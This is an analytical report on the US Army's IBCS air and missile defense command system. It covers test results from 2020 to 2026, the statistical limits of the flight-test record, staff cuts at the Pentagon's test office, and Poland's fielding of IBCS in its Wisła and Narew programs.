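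The software had already determined where the drones were and how to intercept them before the soldiers had to make a decision. General Mike Murray also said the system had "identified, classified, and passed a track to the right shooter". The soldiers mainly had to decide whether to act on the proposed solutions. Defense News reports that IBCS sent them "engagement options", but there were two targets, so the plural may mean only one proposal for each. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the crew compared several launchers, changed a recommendation or rejected one.

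Officials also credit the commander with deciding to use the extra minutes of warning from the Sentinels and fire only one interceptor at each drone. At 250 meters per second, a drone covers 45 kilometers in three minutes, nearly the full width of the test layout. That much extra warning is plausible if the mountains would otherwise have hidden the drones from the Patriot radars until late in their flight.

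It is less clear when the commander made this choice. According to the U.S. Army acquisition report, operators in September 2020 could not change the system's "Computed Method of Fire" during an engagement. This is the rule for how many interceptors to launch and in what order. The commander may therefore have chosen one interceptor per target before the drones took off, knowing where the Sentinels stood.

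The test showed that soldiers could fire on a track built from several radars. It was a weak test of "best shooter" because the two interceptors came from separate launchers at the same battery site. Launchers at the same site are at nearly the same distance and angle from a target, so choosing between them is much easier than choosing between batteries 30 kilometers apart.

The jamming result is also less certain than it first appeared. In its release, Northrop Grumman presented the test as proof that the network is resilient, although the Army had not yet verified the rerouting. The intercepts succeeded despite the loss of that relay, but the remaining radars might have been enough by themselves, so the hits do not show that the network rerouted the data.

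### The second shot and the simulated raids

A week later, on August 20, the battalion faced a cruise missile surrogate and a ballistic missile surrogate at nearly the same time. One Patriot radar cannot watch for a low target and a very high one at once, so the test was well suited to a network. The crew planned to fire a PAC-2 at the cruise missile surrogate and two types of PAC-3 at the ballistic one.

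There was no jamming this time. Both targets were shot down, but one of the PAC-3s, the newer MSE type, never launched, and the other destroyed the target alone. Roque reports in *US Army wrapping up ‘successful' IBCS limited user test* that Rottenborn suspected an error inside the missile and believed IBCS had worked as expected. The Army's own article about the day, *IBCS shoots down ballistic missile threat in third live-fire demo* (Suits, 2020), does not mention the failure.

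Neither live shot approached the scale of a major attack. To test the crews against one, the Army put each through repeated simulated raids over three weeks, with hundreds of threats in a short time. In Breaking Defense's *IBCS Defeats 2 Missiles in Flight* (2020), Rottenborn calls these raids the greatest stress that the soldiers and the system faced. The live shots mainly served to check the Army's computer models, which calculate intercepts hundreds of thousands of times under varied conditions. If a real intercept matches the models' prediction, engineers can put more trust in their predictions for cases that the Army cannot afford to test live.

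That approach depends on good simulators, and DOT&E reported that problems in the tools that imitated Patriot radars and launchers made it harder to judge how effective the system was. The Army had not corrected these problems when the test ended. Officials said the crews had shown they could handle the large raids, but published no count of how many simulated missiles got through.

### Where IBCS still fell short

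The most detailed public results are in the U.S. Army acquisition report, whose performance entries compare IBCS with the systems it was replacing. The entries are dated September 12, 2020. Several refer directly to the soldier test, but others may come from elsewhere.

| Target | IBCS performance in September 2020 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft, missiles that home in on radars, and ballistic missiles that stay in one piece | About the same as the older systems |
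| Ballistic missiles that separate in flight | Intercepts at lower altitudes than the older systems, and occasional shots at the discarded booster |
| Some high-speed threats | Worse than the older systems, mainly because of slower reactions |
| Air-to-surface missiles in particular | Wrong or late classification, which led to failed engagements |

Slow reactions did the most harm when a radar reported a target late. By the time IBCS had worked out an engagement, the intercept would have been too low or too close. A target moving at 1,000 meters per second travels 5 kilometers during a five-second delay. Against these threats, the program missed its formal aim of performing no worse than the older systems.

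Another kind of error is shooting at a ballistic missile's empty booster, which falls near the warhead after the two separate and can look like a target. Hitting the booster does not stop the warhead.

IBCS could defend against aircraft and cruise missiles from nearly all directions, within the limits of the connected radars and launchers. It gave commanders a flexible choice of interceptors and firing rules 99 percent of the time. One exception was that they could not set a method of fire for targets that appeared without warning.

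The Army's test command also assessed the system as available 96 percent of the time, just above the minimum of 95. This cannot be compared with the 6 percent figure from 2016, which was the chance of completing 72 hours without an abort, because availability depends on how fast soldiers repair the system as well as how often it breaks. A system that aborted every 26 hours would still be available 96 percent of the time if each repair took a little over an hour. No public source gives the 2020 equivalent of the 6 percent figure.

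DOT&E found the software more stable and the hardware more reliable than in 2016, but called its analysis preliminary. Like the Army, it found that the air picture sometimes differed between operations centers. Travel restrictions had kept its staff from observing the test in person.

### What the soldiers thought

From August 24 to 28, the battalion practiced packing up IBCS, driving it to a new site and setting it up again, in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Air defense units move to avoid attack or to follow the forces they protect. *Ft. Bliss Air Defense Soldiers provide data* (McCoy, 2020) reports that the soldiers at first found the new drills difficult and slow. Sergeant Kevin Melancon, an engagement operator, was surprised by how much longer it took to prepare the system for a move, and said the equipment needed the attention of the whole unit.

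First Lieutenant Octavio Magana, a platoon leader, called IBCS a "game changer" that gave crews more time to analyze incoming threats. Staff Sergeant Ashton Boyd praised the larger area it could cover. Operators were much more critical in 2016, but an officer of the Army's test command collected the 2020 comments for an Army article. The 2016 complaints came partly from a survey of operators, and the Army has published no comparable survey for 2020.

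### The decision to start production

The Pentagon had little time to study the results. A year before the test, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense Program* (2019) criticized officials' plan to rely on a "quick look" at the data, because Pentagon rules required them to verify first that the system met its operational requirements. Gibson had answered such concerns by promising to delay the decision if the results warranted it. Murray expected the analysis to take about three months. The program's review board met on November 17, about two months after the test ended, and formal approval followed in January 2021.

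DOT&E finished its classified assessment in time for the November meeting and lists it among the reports it did not send to Congress. Its public entry for the following year, *Army Integrated Air & Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, contains no results from the 2020 soldier test. According to the entry, later software testing found deficiencies in some critical capabilities, which led the Army to postpone the start of the next operational test from September 2021 to January 2022.

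## What have the tests since 2021 established?

Soldiers using IBCS have hit their targets in every live missile test that the Army and Northrop Grumman have announced since 2021. Each test with a publicly reported number of targets had one or two. It is much harder to tell how well the system would defend a site against a large raid, or keep running through days of combat. DOT&E's assessment of that has been classified since March 2023. An update was due in early 2026, but neither the Army nor DOT&E appears to have announced it.

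### The July 2021 flight test

In July 2021 a Patriot interceptor destroyed a cruise missile target using a track to which Air Force F-35s had contributed. A Marine Corps radar also sent data to IBCS. This was an advance from ten months earlier, when IBCS could not use outside tracks for engagements.

But it was a single engagement. No published result shows how often another service's data would be accurate enough to fire on, or how quickly an ordinary unit would receive it. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* says the Army's 2023 test campaign included only participants from the Army's own air defense community, and recommends that the Army include the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency in later campaigns.

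### A test in two phases

The initial operational test is the main trial a major weapon must go through before full-rate production. For IBCS, it began in August 2021 with a search for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. That fall, testers played enemy hackers in a trial that also included electronic attack. Soldiers started the main part of the test in January 2022, which is probably why Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman IBCS air and missile defence system complete key test phase* gives the test's length as ten months, while DOT&E dates it from August 2021 to October 2022.

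By January the Army knew that the software had deficiencies, and it split the test in two. Phase 1 ran from January through March 2022. The developers then revised the software, and Phase 2 ran from August to October. Both phases included three kinds of testing:

- In the live-air part, soldiers operated IBCS for long periods with real radars and real aircraft to track.
- In the simulated part, IBCS equipment received artificial data that imitated radars, launchers and incoming threats. Testers call this "software/hardware-in-the-loop".
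- In the missile flights, soldiers fired interceptors at real targets.

The initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E) included only three missile flights, two in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2. In one Phase 1 flight, soldiers intercepted a fast ballistic missile target. In the other, they intercepted two cruise missile targets "in a stressing electronic attack environment", a phrase that Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Details Two New Successful IBCS Flight Tests During IOT&E* takes from Northrop Grumman. DOT&E's public entries do not describe the target of the Phase 2 flight.

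Soldiers found more software deficiencies during Phase 1, so DOT&E planned to use only Phase 2 data to evaluate "integrated defense effectiveness" (roughly, how well the connected radars, launchers and crews protect a site together). This was sensible because results from two versions of the software can't simply be combined. For example, if crews stopped 70 of 100 simulated missiles with the old version and 90 of 100 with the new one, the combined rate of 80 percent would not match how either version performed.

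That plan left less evidence for the verdict on integrated defense. Only one of the three missile flights counted directly toward it, and the rest of the evidence had to come from live-air tracking and simulation. DOT&E still used the Phase 1 data on failures and repair times, along with those from Phase 2, to judge reliability.

### The classified verdict

DOT&E judged the initial test adequate. That is a verdict on the test, and means that it produced enough good data to evaluate IBCS. The verdict on IBCS itself is in the classified report of March 2023, which covers three things:

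- effectiveness, or whether the system gave soldiers what they needed to detect, identify, monitor and engage air threats;
- suitability, which includes how often the system failed, how long repairs took, and whether soldiers could operate it with the training they had;
- survivability, which DOT&E assessed with data from the two cyber trials.

The last item is narrower than it sounds. Cyber data can't show whether an operations center would survive a missile or drone attack.

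Senior officials approved full-rate production of IBCS in April 2023, after they had the classified report, but the report's conclusions can't be inferred from that decision. The Army also received a "conditional materiel release" to issue the system to one test battalion in the United States. Programs normally get a conditional release when their equipment does not yet meet every requirement for general issue.

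Some deficiencies clearly remained. DOT&E's first public recommendation after the test was that the Army complete and demonstrate the corrections listed in the classified report. A year later, it repeated the recommendation and said its evaluation of IBCS had not changed. Outsiders can't tell from these entries whether the deficiencies were minor or would cost lives in combat. There is also no public figure for 2022 to compare with the 2016 estimate of a 6 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a system abort.

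### Why the simulators matter

No test range can launch hundreds of missiles at a battalion, and DOT&E accepts that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible." The best available evidence of how IBCS would perform in a large raid therefore comes from a simulation in which soldiers operate real IBCS equipment.

Its value depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real radar data. Before an operational test, the Army Test and Evaluation Command must accredit the simulation tools, which means certifying that they are good enough for that use. This requires evidence that the software works as designed and that its output matches real measurements.

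A poor simulator can make IBCS look better or worse than it is. If two simulated radars both receive the exact position of every target, neither will have the small heading errors that create false tracks in the field, so the air picture will look unrealistically clean. If the two simulators' clocks instead differ by a tenth of a second, IBCS might split one target into two tracks because of a fault that real radars don't have.

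Each new radar or launcher makes simulation harder, because its program office builds a separate simulator and engineers then have to make all the simulators present the same raid at the same moment. DOT&E recommended an integrated set of simulation tools for IBCS in its annual report for 2022 and in every one since.

DOT&E found the November 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness. The campaign was meant to evaluate the new LTAMDS radar, whose simulation tools were immature and unaccredited. IBCS had no test objectives of its own, so the finding is not a judgment on IBCS. The setup was also small. DOT&E describes one LTAMDS connected to one operations center and four simulated Patriot launchers, with three days of simulation and four days of live-air testing without enemy interference.

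The campaign that began in September 2024 added the IFPC launcher, but the simulation problems persisted for both LTAMDS and IFPC. The two systems also operated on separate IBCS networks, so the campaign could not show whether the software would choose well between a Patriot launcher and an IFPC launcher. DOT&E reported that IFPC showed "some capability" against its intended threats, and it wants more testing before the IFPC production decision.

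In its 2026 test campaign, the Army planned to put LTAMDS, the new Sentinel A4, Patriot launchers and IFPC on one network for the first time. That would be a much better test of "any sensor, best shooter" than any earlier one, because the launchers would carry different interceptors. The campaign was also meant to support testing of the Army's part in the defense of Guam. DOT&E intends to report on LTAMDS in classified form after the campaign, before the Army fields the radar on Guam.

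### The follow-on test of 2025

After the initial test, the Army still had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It planned to do this in a follow-on operational test starting in summer 2024, but the test did not begin until June 2025. By then the Army also wanted the test to cover the upgraded hardware it had received in June 2024.

The plan again combined simulated battles, long periods of live-air operation and one missile flight. It added two cyber trials in simulation and a separate trial of cyber and electronic attack with real aircraft.

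Faulty simulation tools delayed the start of the test. The program improved them enough for the Army's test command to accredit them, but some faults remained, so soldiers had to repeat some of the simulated testing. In March 2026, DOT&E reported that this would delay its assessment of effectiveness until at least the January–March quarter, and that the remaining faults could limit its conclusions. The simulated testing was therefore the weakest part of the test, and it is also the part that bears most directly on large raids.

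In a missile flight test at White Sands on October 2, 2025, soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment identified and destroyed two maneuvering cruise missile targets. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025), an Army statement on the Pentagon's media service, reports "two first-interceptor kills", meaning that the first interceptor fired at each target destroyed it. That doesn't establish how many interceptors the crew launched, since a crew may fire a second before the first arrives. Northrop Grumman's account, in EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test* (2025), gives the number only as "multiple interceptors".

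It is also unclear how difficult the test conditions were. The Army calls the environment "contested", and Sherman (2025) repeats the word in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. "Contested" usually implies jamming, but the Army's statement gives no details of any electronic attack.

The battalion had more experience with IBCS than most units will have. It had worked with it since 2019 and supplied the main operators for the 2023 campaign. Soldiers move on after a few years, but a unit keeps its procedures and some of its instructors. A Patriot battalion newly converted to IBCS might do worse, particularly at setting up the network and handling faults.

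In its statement, the Army called the October flight the culmination of the follow-on test, but the simulated testing still had months left, so the flight was probably just the last live shot.

There is no public confirmation that the test finished in 2026. The Army wanted the results before a general release to Patriot battalions and before its chief of staff decided on fielding in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

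In a July 2026 release on WebWire, Northrop Grumman described IBCS as "fielded for Combatant Commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific". If the equipment is in use there, the chief of staff has presumably approved it, either after a good test result or without waiting for one. The company's wording might also cover equipment assigned to those regions but not yet in service.

The move to full-rate production is no better evidence, because the Pentagon had already approved it in 2023. The Defense Post's *Northrop Grumman Accelerates IBCS Delivery for the US Army* dates the move to November 2025, before the simulated retesting was due to end.

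### 34 successes in a row

In the same July release, Northrop Grumman counts 34 consecutive successful flight tests and 44 intercepts. The latest firings were in late April 2026, one with IFPC and a Sentinel A4, the other with LTAMDS. Kenn Todorov, a company vice president, says soldiers and allies can trust IBCS to deliver "as promised every time."

It is possible to work out how much 34 successes would prove under ideal conditions. Suppose that every flight had the same chance *p* of success and that no result affected another. The chance of 34 successes in a row would then be *p*³⁴. If *p* were 0.90, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so a success rate that low would be hard to believe after such a streak. The usual 95 percent confidence limit is the value of *p* at which the streak would have a 5 percent chance:

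*p*³⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/34) ≈ 0.916.

Under those conditions, the record would support a success rate above about 92 percent. With fewer flights, the result would be much weaker, even if every one succeeded.

| Successful flights counted | Lowest success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, as in Phase 2 of the initial operational test | 5% |
| 3, as in the whole initial operational test | 37% |
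| 34, the company's full count | 92% |

The flights do not meet those conditions, however. They used different radars, interceptors and targets, and the Army changed the software many times between 2021 and the latest flight, so a success with an early version is weak evidence about the current one. For example, if only six of the 34 flights had used the current software and hardware, they would support a success rate of just 61 percent.

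The flights weren't independent either. Many took place on the same range, and the same battalion took part in several. A software flaw that appeared only with 50 targets on the screen would go undetected in all 34 flights for the same reason.

The tests were also planned. Testers choose the target and its route, and can usually postpone a launch if equipment breaks down, whereas an enemy may attack when the defenders are least ready. The company does not explain what it counts as a success. It could reasonably include the August 2020 firing, in which one interceptor never launched but the others destroyed both targets, though such a failure might matter more to a commander short of interceptors.

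The two totals also indicate the scale of the tests. If each of the 34 flights included at least one intercept, at least 24 had exactly one, because 11 flights with two or more would bring total intercepts to at least 45. By comparison, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026) reports that the Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East brought down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. The article does not mention IBCS, but it shows the workload an air defense system may face.

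A high success rate against single targets can still mean losses in a raid. A defense with a 0.92 probability of stopping each missile would stop all 20 missiles in a raid only 19 percent of the time (0.92²⁰). That figure assumes the crew and the network perform as well against 20 targets as against one. Delays, duplicate tracks and broken links can affect many engagements at once, so the real figure could be lower.

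The count is even less informative about misidentification. The published accounts of these flights describe hostile targets for the crew to destroy, and such a test can't show how often soldiers would fire on a friendly aircraft. The live-air phases are more relevant because the crews track real aircraft, but the Army has too few fixed-wing aircraft for them and needs help from other services.

Measuring a rare error takes many trials. If crews correctly identified 300 friendly aircraft in a row under the same ideal conditions, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about 1 percent. At a 1 percent rate, crews in a region with 1,000 friendly flights a day would misidentify ten aircraft daily. Northrop Grumman credits IBCS data with "preventing fratricide", but publishes no error rate to support this.

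Soldiers also hit their targets in a 2016 test that IBCS otherwise failed badly. The flight tests are good evidence that IBCS can produce a track accurate enough to guide an interceptor, with several combinations of radar and launcher. The operational tests matter much more for judging reliability and performance in a raid, but the Pentagon keeps those results classified.

### Cuts at the test office

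Outsiders can't check the classified results, so they depend on DOT&E to do it. On May 27, 2025, days before the follow-on test began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. He argued that it had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to soldiers. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff from 94, including 82 civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

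The office later recovered some of its civilian positions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, lists the authorized civilian positions by area. The positions add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and then 5, and the space and strategic warfare team from 14 to 3 and then 9. GAO does not identify which team covers IBCS.

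DOT&E also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 to 173. IBCS stayed under its oversight, and its staff observed the follow-on test. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter, which quotes GAO at length, is from members of the House and Senate armed services committees who want the cuts reversed.

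GAO found in the letter that Hegseth's order ended the contract support that provided DOT&E's central store of test data, leaving staff without access to it for about two months. If they lost access right after the order, the gap overlapped with the first weeks of the follow-on test. GAO also found that the reorganization restricted access to secure rooms for classified work, which matters for IBCS because DOT&E's findings on it are classified.

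The Army kept testing despite this, because its own test command runs the trials and accredits the simulators. DOT&E approves the test plans, observes the trials and reaches a separate judgment. With fewer specialists, it is less likely to notice that a simulator overstates performance or that a test left out a difficult case. GAO warned more generally that weapons were more likely to reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls".

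There is no direct evidence that the cuts changed any finding on IBCS. In its March 2026 report, published after the cuts, DOT&E still criticized the simulation tools and again recommended improving them.

According to the lawmakers, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports, but it is unclear whether the office has done so. The classified assessment of the follow-on test would never have appeared there, but DOT&E would normally disclose in its annual report whether the test was finished and adequate.

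## How did Poland come to field IBCS, and who else uses it?

Poland agreed to buy IBCS in March 2018, almost three years before the Pentagon authorized initial production for the US Army. In December 2025 it declared its first unit, with two Patriot batteries, fully operational. It has also ordered IBCS equipment for six more Patriot batteries and 23 short-range batteries. The US Army is introducing the system more slowly. Several other governments have looked at it, but apparently none has placed an order.

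### Why Poland wanted an unfinished system

Wisła is Poland's program for medium-range defense against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Poland picked Patriot for it in 2014. A new government reconsidered, chose Patriot again, and then surprised the manufacturers by also asking for IBCS, according to Defense News' *Poland officially signs deal to buy Patriot from US*. Polish newspapers reported in mid-2017 that talks had stalled over this demand. CSIS's *Poland Signs MOU to Acquire Patriot / IBCS* (2017) notes that the US Army did not expect to field IBCS itself until 2022.

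Mariusz Błaszczak, then Poland's defense minister, explained the choice by citing the American and other NATO troops stationed in Poland. He argued in the Polish government's *Agreement for the "WISŁA" system* (2018) that Polish air defenses could work as one with the US Army's if they used IBCS. That benefit was mostly still to come, because American Patriot units were using the traditional control stations, as many still do.

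Poland also wanted one command system for several kinds of weapon. Brigadier General Michał Marciniak, who oversees integrated air defense at the Polish Armament Agency, told Graf in *Fighting Drones, Air Defence. The Armament Agency Presents Its Plan* that a networked command system had been the foundation of Wisła from the start. In 2019 Poland decided to use IBCS for its short-range program, Narew, too. Some had wanted two separate command systems, which would have made it harder for a Narew launcher to fire on a Wisła radar's track. Marciniak says the war in Ukraine proved the decision right, because air defense units there have to spread out to survive, but Poland made the choice before Russia's full-scale invasion, so this was not one of its original reasons.

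American weapons normally go to US forces before foreign ones, so Poland needed an exception, known as a Yockey waiver, to buy IBCS first. In *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump*, Judson (2023) calls the request risky because IBCS was struggling in tests and its schedule had slipped by about four years. Poland signed two years after IBCS failed a soldier test in 2016 and more than two years before it passed one in 2020. Another failure could have left Poland with new radars and launchers but no finished system to connect them.

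Polish officials were optimistic, partly because the Americans had assured them the development plan was realistic, according to Defence24's *Wisła and Patriot Missiles*. Poland also reduced the risk by giving up a more ambitious Polish variant and accepting whatever version of IBCS the US Army would have in 2022.

### What Poland ordered and what it paid

On March 28, 2018, Poland ordered two Patriot batteries with IBCS for $4.75 billion. Polish batteries are unusually large, with two radars each instead of the one in a traditional American battery. Each Polish battery has two fire units, each with one radar and four launchers, for a total of four radars and 16 launchers across the two batteries.

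The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Poland* (2017), a notice sent to the US Congress that November, lists the equipment Poland had requested and gives the cost as $10.5 billion. Besides the radars and launchers, the list includes 208 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, 11 more for tests, 14 engagement operations centers and 15 relays.

Błaszczak presented the lower final price as a negotiating triumph. Poland did save some money by accepting the American configuration and ordering vehicles, communications equipment and command cabins from its own industry. But comparing the final price with $10.5 billion exaggerates the saving, because American notices of this kind give a maximum and governments often sign for much less.

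The second phase of Wisła involves several contracts, and the published figures overlap.

| Date | What Poland agreed to buy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Two Wisła batteries with IBCS | $4.75 billion |
| September 2023 | Elements of six more Wisła batteries | Part of a package with a US ceiling of $15 billion |
| February 2024 | IBCS for those six batteries and 23 Narew batteries, 2024–2031 | About $2.53 billion |
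| March 2025 | Logistics and training equipment for Wisła, to 2032 | Nearly $2 billion |

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Poland* (2023) gives the $15 billion ceiling and lists 48 launchers, 12 LTAMDS radars and up to 644 PAC-3 MSE missiles. The Polish government's *Polish Armed Forces build comprehensive air and missile defence system* (2023) confirms that the minister approved a contract in September 2023 for elements of three squadrons, or six batteries.

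The February 2024 agreement is the main purchase of IBCS itself. According to Altair's *IBCS dla Wisły i Narwii* (2024), the United States had approved the purchase at up to $4 billion. The price covers communications and encryption equipment, software, laboratories, the connection of radars and Narew launchers to IBCS, and range tests of the connected system. Poland is therefore paying for development work as well as finished equipment. The last agreement in the table, described in the Polish government's *Poland and U.S. Strengthen Air Defense* (2025), also supports the batteries Poland already operates.

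### From the first deliveries to full capability

In 2018 the ministry expected both batteries by the end of 2022 and initial operational capability in late 2023 or early 2024. The equipment came a few months late. At the end of March 2023, Judson saw the order's last three relays at Northrop Grumman's plant in Alabama, due to ship to Poland in April. Poland still had a full set of IBCS hardware about a year before the US Army received its first units from initial production.

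Training took longer. Poland declared basic operational capability in 2023, and that October it deployed its first Patriots at Warsaw's Babice airport, as Notes from Poland reports. In March 2024, Northrop Grumman still expected initial operational capability by late summer. Poland declared initial operational capability on December 18, 2024, about a year later than planned in 2018.

The milestone meant the crews of individual fire units had learned their jobs. Altair's *Wstępna gotowość operacyjna Wisły* (2024) describes the exercise that led up to it. Crews identified and classified aircraft, engaged simulated threats to critical infrastructure, and practiced moving to a new area and preparing to fire there. The next stage was to train larger groups, up to the whole squadron, and fire a real interceptor.

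That firing took place on September 16, 2025, at the Ustka range on the Baltic coast. The crew destroyed an MQM-178 Firejet drone, which stood in for a cruise missile, at a distance of more than 25 kilometers. According to Altair's *Pełna gotowość Wisły* (2025), this was the first time anyone had fired a Patriot through IBCS outside the United States. (The US Army's article on the event, Ames (2025), in *Republic of Poland's NAREW Program Successfully Conducts Live-Fire Test*, has the wrong program in its title. The text is about Wisła.)

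The crew used PAC-2 GEM-T interceptors, which Poland had not bought. Polish batteries have only the PAC-3 MSE. Because PAC-2 interceptors depend on a ground radar until they reach the target, a Patriot radar must have had the drone in view. The firing is good evidence that a Polish crew could engage a target through IBCS, but it did not test the interceptor the crew would use in a war or a shot at a target that the Patriot radars could not detect.

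### What the December 2025 declaration covers

On December 18, 2025, Poland declared full operational capability for the 37th Air Defense Missile Squadron, part of the 3rd Warsaw Air Defense Missile Brigade and based at Sochaczew, west of Warsaw. A Polish air defense squadron is roughly equivalent to an American battalion. The declaration covers the two batteries ordered in 2018, with their four radars and 16 launchers, but not the six batteries of the second phase or any part of Narew.

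Poland has declared its IBCS-enabled Patriot system fully operational, but this does not mean the system can defend the whole country. A year earlier, Defence24's *Polish Wisła Air Defence System Reaches Initial Operational Readiness* pointed out that 16 launchers were too few to protect Poland's critical infrastructure. Poland also set its own standard for full operational status. The U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025) refers to "Poland-defined operational milestones", so the declaration is not a substitute for the American test results that remain classified.

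Laird says Wisła provides all-around defense. Each current radar covers about a third of the horizon, so the squadron could cover the full circle by pointing its four radars in different directions. But then few of them would track the same target, and the composite track would be less accurate. The second phase's LTAMDS radars should remove that trade-off.

The network also has little choice of interceptor, because all 16 of its launchers fire the same missile, the PAC-3, which Defence24 priced at more than $6 million in 2018. Poland had planned to add a cheaper interceptor called SkyCeptor in the second phase. Marciniak now expects a medium-range version of the British CAMM missile to fill that role, and Poland has also considered buying the GEM-T. Until a second type arrives, IBCS can't conserve Poland's PAC-3s by recommending a cheaper missile against a drone.

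Neither the US Army's announcement nor Altair's report on the declaration mentions the squadron taking part in the response to Russian drones over Poland. Altair writes that training in December 2025 allowed the squadron to return to the combat readiness system, which suggests that it was not formally on alert for at least part of that year. In September 2026, a Northrop Grumman executive promoting IBCS in Australia said it was defending the skies over Warsaw. That may fairly describe where the batteries are, but it is not evidence that they have engaged a real target.

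### Who commands the Polish batteries?

Altair's account of the December 2024 exercise gives the most detailed public description of the squadron. The squadron had four fire units, which the Poles call fire groups. Each had a command post, a Patriot radar with its interface cabin, a field power station, four launchers, and its own maintenance and spare parts vehicles. A squadron command post above them used IBCS, and relays connected the groups. A battery of Pilica guns and short-range missiles also took part in the exercise.

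The squadron practiced centralized, decentralized and autonomous control of its fire. If the terms mean the same as in American doctrine, autonomous control is for a unit cut off from headquarters and does not mean that software fires by itself. When it reached initial operational capability, the squadron had confirmed that it was ready for autonomous control, which demands the least from the network because each group manages its own equipment.

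Altair does not report who may order a shot in any of these modes, whether one fire group's commander may use another group's launcher, or who decides when two groups can both reach a target. A Polish squadron operates within the national air defense system, so the authority to engage an aircraft may be held well above the unit in Sochaczew. That authority can't be inferred from the equipment, because the same command post could serve a commander with wide authority or one who must ask permission for every shot.

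Of the 14 operations centers in the 2017 request, six were for "engagement operations", six for "current operations" and two for "future operations". These names suggest that the crews who fight the air battle work separately from those who manage the force and those who plan ahead. Polish companies are supplying their own command cabins, which were due to be integrated with the American equipment by 2027.

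### The second phase and Narew

The six additional batteries would bring Poland to eight, with 64 launchers. Official delivery dates have varied. *Polish IAMD programmes review and perspectives* (Jaworski, 2024), a presentation by the Armament Agency's air defense chief, gives 2028 to 2030. In March 2025, the government expected the first two batteries in 2026 or 2027 and the rest by 2029. That December, the defense minister expected the 48 additional launchers between 2027 and 2029, according to Polskie Radio.

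Other steps may take longer than delivering the launchers. The batteries also need LTAMDS radars, which are not yet in full-rate production. The first squadron took more than two and a half years to reach full capability after its last IBCS delivery. If later crews take as long, batteries delivered in 2029 would be fully operational in about 2032, although those crews will be able to learn from experienced Polish instructors.

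Narew is the larger test of "any sensor, best shooter" because it would connect equipment that has no American counterpart. Its main interceptor, the CAMM-ER, comes from the European company MBDA. Poland has ordered more than 1,000 of them and nearly 140 launchers adapted to work with IBCS, according to MESKO's *EXECUTIVE AGREEMENTS FOR THE IMPLEMENTATION OF THE NAREW and PILICA+ PROGRAMS*. Jaworski gives the exact number of launchers as 138, in 46 fire units, with deliveries from 2027 to 2035. That works out to three launchers per fire unit and two fire units for each of the 23 batteries in the IBCS agreement. (*Poland Advances Air Defence Programme With New Integration Centre in Gdynia* (2026) puts the final number at 11 batteries, which does not fit the official figures.)

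Marciniak lists four kinds of Polish sensor that engineers are connecting to IBCS through Narew:

- Sajna, the radar for the Narew fire units;
- Bystra, a smaller mobile radar that also serves the very-short-range Pilica+ units;
- P-18PL, an early-warning radar;
- a passive location system, which detects aircraft from signals that they emit or reflect and does not transmit anything itself.

The last of these could be especially useful. With a passive system on the network, crews could keep their radars silent, and so harder to find, until the system gave them an approximate direction to search. Marciniak does not address whether the system's tracks will be accurate enough to fire on.

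The two countries divide the work. Northrop Grumman agreed to integrate Sajna and Bystra under an offset agreement, in which a foreign supplier promises work or technology to the buyer's industry. Altair's *Kolejna umowa na offset dla Wisły* (2024) values the whole agreement at more than 300 million zlotys. Poland has also replaced some American parts of IBCS with its own. Marciniak says some components now communicate over Polish radio networks, an idea others at first considered too bold.

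Most of this was still ahead in late 2026. Under the schedule Marciniak gave in 2025, the first tests of the whole Wisła–Narew system are planned for 2027 and live firings at White Sands for 2028. In the spring of 2026, the state-owned arms group PGZ and a Polish naval technology center signed an agreement to build a center in Gdynia for integrating Narew's components. Northrop Grumman counts CAMM among the missiles that have worked with IBCS, but a demonstration is much simpler than operating 46 fire units on a network.

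Poland already has a few CAMM launchers in service. It ordered an interim version of Narew, called Little Narew, in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and received the first equipment six months later. Jaworski's outline of Little Narew does not include IBCS, whereas those of Wisła and the full Narew do. Poland could field a short-range missile with a Polish radar within months, but connecting such equipment to the rest of its air defenses will take most of a decade.

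Polish ministers have gone further and described F-35 fighters and artillery launchers as part of the same network. American F-35s have contributed to an IBCS track in a test, but Poland has not reported a similar trial, and its first complete ground network has yet to be tested.

### American battalions, Europe and the Pacific

The US Army chose the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, to be the first unit to receive IBCS for regular service. The battalion, based at Fort Bliss, had operated the system in its tests. In March 2024 the program manager, Colonel Chris Hill, told Defense Daily that the battalion would get its equipment that December. The Army had earlier aimed for the end of September, and Hill attributed the delay to the availability of units. Two more battalions were to follow by July 2025, but it is unclear whether they received the system on time.

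Fielding overseas is also hard to confirm. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defense, described Army plans, dating from around early 2025, to send IBCS to Europe, the Indo-Pacific and Guam within 12 months. In a September 2026 release, Northrop Grumman repeated its July statement that the system is fielded in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, but named no battalion or base there. Some equipment has probably reached these regions, but the evidence is much stronger for the squadron at Sochaczew than for any American unit overseas.

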